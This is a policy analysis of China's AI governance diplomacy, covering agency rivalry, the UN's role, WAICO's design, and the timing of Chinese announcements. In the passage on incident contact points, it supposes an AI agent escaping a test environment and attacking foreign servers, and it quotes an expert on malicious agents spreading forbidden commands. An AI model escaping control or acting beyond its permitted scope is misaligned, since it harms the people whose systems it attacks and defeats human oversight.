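Most foreign readers see only the small part of this literature available in translation, and translators choose what they expect their readers to find important. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translated an article by scholars at Huaqiao University as *A Reshaped World?*. Its summary emphasizes that leadership in AI will affect the distribution of power between countries, the ability to set standards and the control of information. This is a sensible choice for readers in Washington, but many such choices together can give foreign readers a distorted view of the literature.

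In a hypothetical example, Chinese scholars publish 1,000 articles on AI governance, of which 100 are mainly about rivalry with the United States. Translators choose 20% of those and 2% of the rest, so foreigners who rely on translations see 20 articles on rivalry and 18 on other subjects. Rivalry would then be the main subject of more than half the translations but only a tenth of the originals. An organization worried about AI accidents might instead choose articles on loss of control and overestimate how common that concern is.

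Chinese analysts would also often be wrong if they took any one American think tank publication for the government's plan. Lang and Zhang treat American think tanks as a guide to Western policy, but the publications they collected disagree about whether export controls work and whether talk of human extinction is justified.

Another common worry is that Chinese authors soften in English what they say frankly in Chinese. One of Cai's articles allows a small test. In the English abstract, Cai says that China's approach offers "an alternative institutional pathway". Fudan's Chinese notice about the article calls the approach an institutional choice "different from the Western path" (有别于西方路径). The Chinese wording is more pointed, but Fudan staff may have written it, and the English abstract also contrasts China's approach with those of the United States and the European Union.

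English texts can be just as direct. The English abstract of Cai (2025), *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance*, lists "the imbalance of discourse power" among the main problems of AI governance. Lang and Zhang's advice to expand the influence of Chinese technology and rules is also available in English, in a publication that Fudan hopes foreign scholars will read. These scholars evidently do not see influence as an embarrassing aim to hide from foreigners.

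## Which parts of the Chinese state shape its position

Chinese scholars advise many parts of the government, and those parts want different things from AI diplomacy. Diplomats sign China's agreements, while an internet regulator and an economic planning agency issued two new proposals in July 2026. None of them has authority over the army. Foreign governments therefore have to work out whose aims they are seeing and whether the officials they meet can deliver what they promise.

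### What each body does and wants

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates for China and speaks for it at the UN. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement. Within the ministry, the Department of Arms Control has a surprisingly large role in AI. Qiao-Franco and van Beek cite a 2022 position paper on AI ethics, a mostly civilian subject, that the ministry filed under this department. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's AI coordinator, headed the department when China and the United States held arms control talks in November 2023. Other diplomats handle resolutions, votes and seats in international organizations. The ministry gains standing from almost any initiative that other countries join.

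The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek consider its influence on domestic AI policy decisive. It is also a party body, serving as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The CAC favours tighter control of AI than the ministries for industry and science do. Abroad, it gains when other governments accept that each state may regulate its own internet.

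The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. Its claim to a role in AI diplomacy comes partly from "AI+", a domestic programme to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, named global cooperation as one of six priority fields in its opinions on "AI+". The NDRC then issued the programme's roadmap, as Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*. It has also published a collection of Chinese AI projects abroad for three years running, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Foreign demand would help the industries that the NDRC promotes.

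The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees commercial uses of AI, and the Ministry of Science and Technology regulates research. Both tend to favour looser rules. They could gain markets and research partners from diplomacy, but an agreement that slowed Chinese laboratories would work against their main task. In 2025 Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected the two ministries to gain influence relative to the security agencies, because growth was weak and China felt it was behind the United States. But neither ministry led on the July 2026 proposals.

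Party commissions coordinate the agencies below them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe a leading group for science and technology that brought together the party, the military and the ministries. In a 2023 reorganization, the party replaced this group with its own Central Science and Technology Commission. A separate commission oversees foreign affairs, and Wang Yi runs its office. These commissions publish little, so outsiders rarely learn what they decided about a particular proposal.

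The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The Ministry of National Defense handles relations with foreign armed forces but does not command the army. Military leaders have reason to keep their AI systems secret and free of foreign limits, though they would also benefit from rules that made a rival's systems less likely to start a war by accident.

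Shanghai's interests are more local. The city hosts WAICO's headquarters, and Chinese local governments can attract AI companies with cheap land, grants and loans. In July 2024 the government of Xuhui, a Shanghai district, helped launch the West Bund Dialogue, a network on AI safety and governance whose co-sponsors include Huawei and research arms of Alibaba and Tencent. Two days before the 2025 WAIC opened, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Cheng, 2025, *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S.*). Such events bring the city investors and prestige regardless of what the delegates agree on.

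### Who issued the main documents

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. The CAC released the text, and the Foreign Ministry also published it. Whoever drafted it, other officials have since treated it as settled. In September 2024, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework that it said would implement the initiative. When a UN commission took up science and technology in the age of AI in November 2025, China (2025) submitted the two-year-old initiative as its contribution. Reusing a text Xi has approved is safe for diplomats, and it avoids the need to get several ministries to agree on a new one.

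The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan has no named author. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the World Artificial Intelligence Conference as the issuer. Several ministries and the Shanghai government host the conference together, so all of them can share credit for the plan, and outsiders cannot tell who wrote which of its thirteen points.

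The CAC, "together with relevant parties", proposed a global initiative on AI agents on 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's speech at WAIC. AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* notes that the initiative is not a binding agreement. The same day, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for AI cooperation and development, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

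The CAC wants AI agents from different companies and countries to identify one another and work together. A travel agent's AI system in Kenya, for example, might need to book a room through a hotel's system in China. Under the principles described on state television, each system would have a trusted identity, its actions would be traceable, and someone would be clearly responsible for them. Ou Zhonghong, a computer scientist in Beijing, told the broadcaster that without such trust a malicious agent could spread false information and forbidden commands through a network to factories, hospitals and banks.

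The table compares the CAC's ten points with the NDRC's eight actions.

| Subject | CAC initiative on agents | NDRC cooperation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Respect differences between countries' data rules; set up a framework for moving data across borders | Build "trusted data spaces" across borders and share high-quality datasets |
| Infrastructure | Shared networks through which agents can connect | Affordable computing for developing countries |
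| Standards | Open international standards for agents to work together | Closer alignment of AI strategies, rules and technical standards |
| Business | A global industrial chain for agents | Platforms for industrial cooperation between countries |
| Safety | Safeguards over an agent's whole life; attention to its effects on cybersecurity | Shared warnings of cyber threats; prevention of misuse; research on making AI easier to explain |
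| Closing theme | A shared community in cyberspace | Scientific public goods for the Global South and the UN's development goals |

Each agency wrote about what it knows. The NDRC mostly lists things that countries can build, supply or share, and puts safety cooperation seventh out of eight. The CAC focuses more on the terms on which systems connect. It asks states to respect different "governance models and value choices", which would protect its own censorship rules. Its closing slogan is one that Chinese internet officials have used for years.

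Neither agency mentions loss of control, although Xi did so the same day. The CAC wants groups of agents to develop from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration" (从“可控交互”向“自主协同”). This is a technical goal, and the CAC also calls for the responsible release of agents, but the wording suggests that the regulator is not preoccupied with runaway AI.

### One strategy or competing agencies

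These documents could reflect either a single strategy or competition between agencies. If leaders decide what China wants and agencies carry it out, agency documents should follow instructions from above and divide the work sensibly. If each agency uses diplomacy to expand its own authority, the proposals are likely to overlap, with no explanation of how they fit together.

The history of the initiative on agents is consistent with a single strategy. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a domestic policy on agents to implement the State Council's "AI+" opinions, according to a translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the policy already included a plan for China to "actively participate in international standards-setting" for agents. The CAC took the subject abroad ten weeks later. Forkast, a technology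 news site, describes the speed as evidence of a "deliberate, synchronized strategy". One of the experts who explained the initiative on state television works for a research institute under the industry ministry, which suggests that the ministry did not oppose it.

Other signs of unity are weaker. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but Guterres was a guest at the opening ceremony. The shared release date is weak evidence because rival agencies would also want to publish on the day Xi was speaking.

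The contents of the two July texts fit competition better. Every subject in the NDRC's plan also appears in some form in the CAC's initiative, yet neither text mentions the other or WAICO, which was founded the day before. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) nevertheless calls the NDRC's plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The CAC had another outlet in the World Internet Conference, which grew out of an annual event that the CAC helps to run. According to China Daily (2026), the conference scheduled its own forum on agents in Xi'an for 22 July. If leaders had wanted WAICO to be the only channel, standards for agents would have been an obvious subject to give it.

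WAICO has at least two sponsors in Beijing. The NDRC and the Foreign Ministry jointly held a meeting for WAICO's members the day after the signing, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). Zhitongcaijing (2026) reported on 31 July that an NDRC list of tasks included building the organization. Qilu Evening News reported that officials at an NDRC press conference on 3 November said China was turning WAICO into a working body.

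WAICO's planned work suits both sponsors. State television listed three areas: capacity building, matching supply and demand for "AI+" projects, and support for the UN. Diplomats can use the capacity building and UN work, while planners can use the matching service to find partners for Chinese industry. This mix could be a sensible division of labour or a compromise between two agencies that both wanted the organization. Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that Chinese ministries often sign policies together to secure one another's support, so joint announcements do not help outsiders tell which it is.

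Their report gives the most direct account of rivalry. They describe ministries with competing interests that "vie for leverage" and find that ministries often choose policy tools without direct input from the State Council or the top party leadership. They also doubt that Xi or the party intervenes in the details of AI policy. But they were writing mainly about domestic regulation, more than a year before Xi's speech at WAIC. Foreign policy is more centralized, and Xi has personally promoted both the 2023 initiative and WAICO.

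A mixture of the two hypotheses fits the evidence best. Leaders choose the themes and approve the large commitments, and agencies fill in the content with work they already wanted to do. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote for DigiChina that officials on the main stage signalled broad ambitions in careful language. The smaller sessions dealt with open questions, such as whether AI agents should have legal liability and which standards should apply when agents from different countries interact.

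Observers may disagree about China's motives partly because they are reading different agencies' documents. The NDRC's plan presents a government looking for partners and markets, while the CAC's text supports the view that China wants rules that protect state control. The leadership presumably accepts both aims, but it is hard to tell from either text which one it puts first.

### Whether negotiators can commit the other agencies

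State television reported that joining WAICO would place no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, so the Foreign Ministry could sign without asking laboratories or the military to give anything up. An agreement to test models before release or to report escapes would be much harder, because even if diplomats signed it, the CAC and the ministries for industry and science would have to write the rules and make companies obey them.

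The first government talks on AI between China and the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, included some of the necessary Chinese officials. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. China's announcement listed the CAC, the NDRC, both of those ministries and two party bodies that deal with foreign relations, but no military organization. Civilian regulators could therefore hear American concerns directly, but they would normally need higher-level approval to accept new limits.

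It is less clear who manages the dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September 2026. The Foreign Ministry deferred to a "competent department", which suggests that another body handles at least part of it, perhaps the economic negotiators who had already discussed AI. If economic officials lead, they may be able to connect AI to trade and chips, but they do not regulate models.

Which agency runs the planned channel for AI incidents could affect how quickly China warns the United States. Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese company's test environment and begins attacking servers in the United States. The company tells its regulator, which must decide whether the event is serious, inform senior officials and get permission to tell a foreign government before the contact point can warn Washington. If the CAC runs the contact point, the first report may reach it within hours, whereas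 diplomats or trade officials in that role may first hear about the attack from the Americans.

If a single strategy governs Chinese conduct, a negotiator needs to persuade only the leadership, because the agencies will follow. If agencies compete, a regulator that had no part in the talks may interpret the agreement narrowly or leave another agency to carry it out. A foreign government can guard against this by asking China to name the responsible agency and a deadline in writing, then checking whether that agency issues an order to companies. American diplomats likewise cannot commit the Pentagon or a private laboratory on their own authority.

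Military systems need approval at an even higher level. A Foreign Ministry arms control official can negotiate wording about autonomous weapons, but only the Central Military Commission can order the army to follow it. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed in person that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi heads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, so he could speak for all three. The military crisis communications in the September package may also let Washington reach the Chinese armed forces without going through a civilian contact point.

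## Why China prefers the United Nations, and why it also built its own body

China usually calls the United Nations the "main channel" (主渠道) for AI governance, whichever agency drafts the statement. In its October 2023 initiative, China supported discussing an international AI governance body within the UN framework. Less than three years later, it founded such a body, WAICO, outside the UN system. Either China's preference for the UN is weaker than its diplomats suggest, or WAICO offers China something the UN does not.

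### What "main channel" means

Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), both at Fudan University, define "main channel" in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, an article on the UN's role in AI governance. In their view, a main channel connects the many bodies that work on AI, aligns their norms and provides services to the public. Other organizations cooperate with it voluntarily, and it has no exclusive right to lead. It does more than coordinate technical work, but it cannot compel states as a regulator could. China put the phrase into a Shanghai declaration in 2024 and then into the 2025 action plan.

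Under this definition, China can support the UN and still found another organization, as long as the new one follows the UN's lead. The definition also commits China to little, because a main channel of this kind cannot force anyone to act.

### What China gains from the UN

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, so China can win there with the support of many small countries. The G77 includes 133 of the UN's 193 members, not counting the State of Palestine, which has no vote. That is four more than a two-thirds majority requires when everyone votes.

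The negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the Assembly adopted in September 2024, show how much influence those numbers bring. Xu Peixi (2026), who directs a cyberspace governance centre at the Communication University of China, follows the compact's drafts in *The Dual Tracks of International AI Governance Debates under the UN Framework*. The first draft, in April, recognized the UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance, as the G77 and China wanted. The US government and American companies wanted the UN to have little or no role. "Central" became "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" from July onwards.

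Xu calls the result a compromise that leans towards the Global South, since the United States failed to keep the UN out. But the wording moved steadily away from what the G77 and China preferred, despite their large majority. The negotiators wanted consensus, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies could withhold it.

The UN also leaves the final decisions to governments, which would suit China if Michael Caster is right that it dislikes multistakeholder governance. Jiang and Jiang nevertheless write approvingly of companies and experts taking part in UN work. Technology executives sat on the UN's 39-member advisory body on AI, and Microsoft and the Spanish company Telefónica co-chair a UNESCO business council on AI ethics. China loses little by accepting such advisers, because only governments vote on the resolutions that follow.

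Jiang and Jiang's article does not directly support the idea that China values the UN because it is weak. The article lists several weaknesses: UN departments have overlapping responsibilities, most of their tools are voluntary, and the search for consensus keeps negotiators away from sensitive subjects. For example, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI that the General Assembly set up in August 2025 deal only with non-military uses. A government that feared new obligations might like these weaknesses, but Jiang and Jiang present them as faults that China should help to correct, and warn that minimal agreements could prevent effective governance.

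A simpler reason is that China is excluded from other forums. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, which adopted its AI principles in 2019. The G20, where China does have a seat, then drew on those principles, so China endorsed ideas it had no part in writing. The OECD also houses the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of mostly advanced economies, and the G7's later "Hiroshima process" built on the work of the OECD and GPAI. Even if China had no particular attachment to the UN, it would want states to write the rules where it has a vote.

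Chinese officials may also sincerely believe that only the UN has the standing to speak for everyone. Jiang and Jiang offer some evidence that UN texts influence countries. Nearly a hundred countries have used, are using or plan to use UNESCO's method to assess their readiness for AI. Tanzania used UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to guide its national strategy, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it when ruling on judges' use of generative AI.

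China's praise for the UN is weak evidence of its motives, because a government would praise the UN whether it believed in the UN's legitimacy or wanted influence. China's conduct when a UN body might act against it is better evidence.

### When a UN process threatens to constrain China

In July 2024, for example, the third draft of the Digital Compact entered a "silence procedure", which meant it would pass unless a state objected within 72 hours. Australia and others objected over data flows and AI governance. According to Xu, the G77 and China then objected to the fourth draft because they thought its human rights language was too broad. The negotiators deleted some of that language, and all member states accepted the fifth draft in September. China and its partners had used the consensus rule to remove wording they disliked, just as the United States and its partners had. Xu describes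 the objection as the group's, so the episode does not show how hard China itself pushed.

China had more at stake in October 2022, after the UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Western governments asked the Human Rights Council to debate the report. The Council rejected the motion by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Twelve of the Council's members at the time have since joined WAICO. Ten of them, including China, voted against the debate, and Brazil and Malaysia abstained.

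China also has preferences among UN forums. The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons, but China favours talks under an existing weapons convention, where states decide by consensus and China can therefore block any result. In the Assembly, a majority can adopt a resolution over China's objections.

This record suggests that China is more attached to UN forums where governments make the decisions, and where it can find a majority or block a text, than to the UN as a whole. The same is true of other large powers. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, but in September 2025 the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. China's support has been steadier, but the UN has asked less of it on AI than on human rights, and no UN body has yet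 proposed to inspect Chinese laboratories.

### What China gained from internet diplomacy

China and many developing countries have argued for more than twenty years that governments should have more control over the internet. China's main principle is cyber sovereignty, the idea that each state should decide how the internet works and what people can read within its borders. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in 2003 and 2005, a discussion about access for poorer countries turned into a dispute about American power. ICANN, a non-profit in California, managed the internet's domain names under a contract with the US government, and China wanted an intergovernmental arrangement instead.

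The summit gave China useful language. In 2003 the governments there agreed that making public policy for the internet was a sovereign right of states. Two years later, a UN working group defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". This definition recognized a distinct role for governments but did not put them in charge of the others.

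China did not get UN control of domain names. The United States ended its contract with ICANN in 2016, and Xu thinks anger over American dominance and Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance contributed to the decision. But oversight passed to a worldwide community of companies, engineers, users and governments, and ICANN remained in California.

A 2012 conference on telecommunications rules showed that a majority cannot bind countries that refuse to sign a treaty. China and 88 other countries signed the new treaty, but the United States and 54 others refused. UN talks on cyber conflict, which began in 1998, have produced principles and a permanent forum, but no treaty on how states should behave. China did better on cybercrime. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a binding convention after a process that Russia had started with Chinese support, despite American and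 European objections. Jiang and Jiang call it the only global "hard law" on the internet and digital governance.

China could filter the internet within its territory without anyone's permission because it controlled the networks there. UN diplomacy mainly helped China defend what it was already doing, and was much less effective at giving it control over resources that belonged to others.

Xu sees the internet experience as a success that China is now repeating and updating. The 2023 initiative, for instance, extends the principle of non-interference from digital affairs to AI. But Xu doubts that AI governance can fully follow the same path, because great-power competition is more intense and the UN has not agreed on a definition of the subject.

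The internet precedent also suggests a practical reason for WAICO. Companies and a few governments control the most valuable resources in AI, such as advanced chips and models, and the General Assembly can only recommend sharing them. An organization with its own budget could rent computing power for a member or pay to train its engineers without waiting for the United States to agree.

### What is known of WAICO's design

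WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but that alone does not make it answerable to any UN body. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement also includes the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which China has long used for its Belt and Road programme. China gains a little discourse power when it persuades other governments to sign a treaty containing one of its diplomatic slogans.

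Neither China's open invitation nor the ministry's summary of the agreement mentions a political test for members. The summary and the legislature's ratification decision leave out how members vote and who appoints the head of the secretariat, and the funding remains unclear.

These rules would be better evidence of China's aims than its statements about the UN. For example, China holds more than a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which is also based in China and operates outside the UN. The bank's most important decisions require three-quarters of the votes, so China can block them alone. If WAICO's 38 founding members had one vote each, China would have less than 3% of the total.

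Equal votes would make it harder for China to dictate WAICO's decisions, but it could still have a lot of influence. As the host, China can offer buildings and staff, and its officials can visit the secretariat every day. Members may also hesitate to outvote a government that pays for most of the projects. Fixed contributions from all members and an elected head from another country would reduce that influence, and China would be unlikely to accept both if it mainly wanted control.

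### Complement, voting bloc or hedge

China presented WAICO in July 2025 as a useful supplement that would support the UN's central role. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* made the case for it in a November 2026 commentary, *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, arguing that governance lagged behind the technology, developing countries had too little representation, and the existing system was badly fragmented.

The point about fragmentation is awkward, because a new organization adds to the problem unless it takes over work from others. Jiang and Jiang report that 53 UN entities already listed 729 AI projects in July 2025, up 79% in a year. They warn that small groups outside the UN could draw governments' attention away from it, especially groups with shared interests and faster procedures. They mainly mean Western alliances and do not discuss WAICO, but the warning could apply to it too, because a poor country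 with only a few officials who understand AI has to choose which meetings they attend.

The best argument that WAICO complements the UN is that China could not easily have built the same thing inside it. The United States had resisted even the word "central" in a non-binding text, so it would probably have opposed a large new UN agency for AI, and a treaty among willing countries was quicker.

The same facts also fit the view that WAICO is a hedge. If the United States can keep the UN weak, or if a UN process turns against Chinese interests, China can work through WAICO, which has no G7 members. While WAICO trains officials and runs projects, it is hard to tell whether it is a complement to the UN or a hedge. If both bodies worked on the same rules and China put its effort into WAICO's version, that would suggest a hedge.

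Arindrajit Basu expects China to use WAICO to coordinate positions at the UN, but there are limits to what this could achieve. The 38 founders have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, far short of a majority. They could still be useful if they agreed on a draft in Shanghai and backed it together in New York. But the Xinjiang vote suggests that many of them sided with China before WAICO existed, so WAICO would probably mostly organize support that China already had. The founders also disagree on some important subjects. By 2017, six countries that later joined WAICO, including Brazil and Pakistan, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, while Russia was resisting a quick agreement even on how to define them.

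### Mapping WAICO among existing institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organization with 14 other AI institutions and agreements shortly before the signing. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, read each one's founding texts and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles. They then calculated a single score:

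orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how widely each one admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership.

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
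| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organization is open to all states and also emphasizes sovereignty and development as strongly as WAICO would. They see this combination as the clearest explanation for why China is creating it.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Because the formula adds three principles and subtracts only two, a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1.0, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, so one small change in the coding could give the two the same score. The researchers acknowledge that others might score individual cases differently, and they have not tested how far separate coders would agree.

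The explanation of motive is weaker still, because a government would have reason to found an organization that was open to everyone and promised development whether it wanted votes, customers or fairer access to AI.

Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO will compete with Western-led groups, complement the UN or coordinate developing countries. They favour the last, which they call "a caucus with an address". They also predicted that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, that joining would carry no political condition, and that few members would also belong to GPAI.

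The July signatures fit these predictions well. Few governments belong to both organizations, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do, so some evidently see no need to choose between them. However, China would probably have attracted similar members whether it wanted a complement to the UN, a voting bloc or a hedge, so the predictions are more useful for identifying who would join than for explaining what China wants from its members.

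A formal link between WAICO and the UN would be better evidence of China's purpose. Like WAICO, the International Atomic Energy Agency is an independent organization, but a 1957 agreement requires it to report to the General Assembly and, when necessary, to the Security Council. If WAICO agreed to report in a similar way, governments that had not joined it could question its work in a forum that China does not host. China would have little reason to accept this if it wanted WAICO mainly to avoid UN scrutiny.

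## What the timing of Chinese announcements shows

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China's 2025 action plan came three days after an American one. Such close timing is often poor evidence that China was reacting to Washington, because governments usually spend months writing their announcements and release them at scheduled events.

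### Paired dates

The table pairs China's main moves with events elsewhere, including some that came after the Chinese move.

| Chinese move | Event elsewhere | China's timing |
|---|---|---|
| Xi announces a BRICS study group on AI, 23 August 2023 | Britain publishes the dates of its Bletchley Park summit, 24 August 2023 | 1 day before |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Updated US chip controls, 17 October 2023 | 1 day after |
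| The same initiative | US executive order on AI and G7 code of conduct, 30 October 2023 | 12 days before |
| The same initiative | Bletchley Park summit, 1–2 November 2023 | 14 days before |
| China-led UN resolution, 1 July 2024 | US-led UN resolution, 21 March 2024 | 102 days after |
| Capacity-building plan, 25 September 2024 | US partnership on AI for developing countries, 23 September 2024 | 2 days after |
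| Action plan and WAICO proposal, 26 July 2025 | US AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | 3 days after |
| The same WAICO proposal | Launch of Pax Silica, December 2025 | Over 4 months before |
| WAICO signing, 16 July 2026 | US executive order on frontier AI, 2 June 2026 | 44 days after |
| The same signing | Second Pax Silica summit, 25–26 June 2026 | 20 days after |

The order of announcements alone does not prove that one was a reaction to another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed Xi's announcement, and Britain's summit notice followed the announcement of the BRICS study group, but hardly anyone would argue that either was a reply.

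Li Qiang proposed WAICO more than four months before the creation of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. The dates therefore rule out the popular explanation that China proposed WAICO in response to Pax Silica, which could at most have made China hurry or recruit harder. George Chen described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, and Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that some American policy circles see it the same way.

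Observers can also choose among several Western events to explain the timing of one Chinese announcement. For the 2023 initiative there are four, including the chip controls. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* (Huang, 2023) called the timing "striking" because the initiative came just before both the Bletchley summit and a new round of G7 talks. The news site International Business Times instead mentioned that the United States and Singapore had recently aligned their AI governance frameworks.

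### How often dates match by chance

Suppose there are twelve notable Western AI events a year, far enough apart that the weeks around them do not overlap. A Chinese announcement is within seven days of an event if it falls on the same day or up to a week either side, a window of 15 days. For an announcement on a random date, the chance is:

12 × 15 ÷ 365 = 49%

Being within a week of a Western event is therefore about as surprising as a coin landing heads. An announcement one to three days after an event is less likely:

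12 × 3 ÷ 365 = 10%

Three of the five main Chinese moves since 2023 fall in that narrower window: the initiative, the capacity-building plan and the action plan. If the five dates were random, the chance of at least three falling in the window would be less than 1%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people notice such pairs when the dates are close. If China made fifteen comparable announcements over the period, there is about an 18% chance that at least three would fall one to three days after a Western event by coincidence.

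Analysts also have to judge which Western events to count. If 12 events fall at random through the year, some of their windows overlap, and the chance that a Chinese announcement falls within a week of one drops to about 40%. With 24 events, the chance rises to about 63%.

The WAICO signing also came soon after another announcement. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a short statement calling for new institutions to steer AI. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, contrasts the statement with WAICO, which China and 28 other countries founded that week. A treaty among 29 governments was obviously not a reply to a statement published three days earlier.

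### Scheduled events and drafting time

A shared diplomatic calendar explains the timing of some of the closest pairs of American and Chinese announcements better than chance does. In September 2024, ministers from both countries were in New York for the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week, when governments make many of their offers to developing countries.

The July 2025 plans also had dates set in advance. In January, President Trump ordered officials to produce the American plan within 180 days, by 22 July. China released its own at the opening of WAIC. Shanghai chooses a new date for the conference each year, and in 2024 it opened on 4 July. The organizers could have chosen the 2025 date to fall just after the American deadline, but there is no public evidence that they did. Even then, they would have chosen it months ahead, before they could read the American plan.

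Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China had a 60% chance of publishing its plan within three days after the American one if it was reacting, and a 10% chance if it chose a date at random. The timing would then favour a reaction by six to one. But if China had already decided to publish at WAIC, its plan would have come out on 26 July whatever Washington did, and the timing would not be evidence of a reaction.

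The chip controls are unlikely to have caused the 2023 initiative, because Chinese officials had less than a day to respond to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) is dated 17 October in Washington, which is 12 hours behind Beijing at that time of year. Xi announced the initiative in Beijing the next morning. Officials could have added a sentence overnight, but they could hardly have written the whole initiative and had it approved.

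China had been complaining about American restrictions for almost a year, so the initiative's drafters did not need to add a new complaint. Huang traces the complaint to a November 2022 position paper, which condemned "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", and to a speech at the UN Security Council in July 2023. The initiative was probably a response to American technology policy as a whole, including the original chip controls of October 2022, and would have read much the same without the 2023 update to those controls.

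The Bletchley summit is a more plausible influence. Bletchley Park (2023) published the summit's dates on 24 August, which gave China eight weeks to prepare a short statement of principles. China's ambassador sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General nine days before the summit began (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). China may well have wanted its own text in circulation before Britain's guests agreed on theirs. However, the Kremlin had said in July that Vladimir Putin would attend the Belt and Road Forum in October, so China did not choose the forum's month in response to Britain's dates, and at most put AI on the agenda because of them.

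China's UN resolution on AI may be the announcement most likely to have been a reaction to an American one, even though the gap between the two is the longest of any pair. If China disliked the American UN resolution of March 2024, or envied its success, it would have needed weeks to draft a rival text and more weeks to find co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted the Chinese text 102 days after the American one, which fits that explanation well. The timing also fits the possibility that China had planned a resolution on capacity building since announcing its initiative.

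WAICO took even longer, 355 days from proposal to signing. The American moves of June 2026 came much too late to have prompted it.

### Better evidence of a reaction

A late change to a Chinese text would be much stronger evidence of a reaction to the United States than the text's publication date. If an early July draft of the 2025 action plan lacked a response to the American plan and the published version included one, the obvious explanation would be that China added it in reaction. An official's account of why the passage was added would also help, as would an announcement that China rushed out with no conference or summit to attach it to.

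Such evidence probably exists for WAICO. Other founding governments presumably saw drafts of the agreement before signing it, so their officials would know whether China changed anything after Pax Silica's launch or its June summit.

The clearest reaction so far was by the United States to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported in August on a draft American letter warning partner countries that they could not also join China's framework. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) quotes the State Department's draft as warning against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter was undated and still unsent in mid-August, and it named neither China nor WAICO. It was still probably a reaction to China, because the warning is hard to explain without a rival body that partners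 might join. One partner, Kazakhstan, had joined Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

Even if the Chinese plan was a response to the American plan of July 2025, the American plan was itself partly a response to earlier Chinese diplomacy. Basu notes that its limited material on diplomacy is about countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

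### American withdrawal as an opening

China could also be taking advantage of a long period in which the United States is less active abroad. If so, China would attempt more while American opposition is weak, though its announcements need not fall on particular days.

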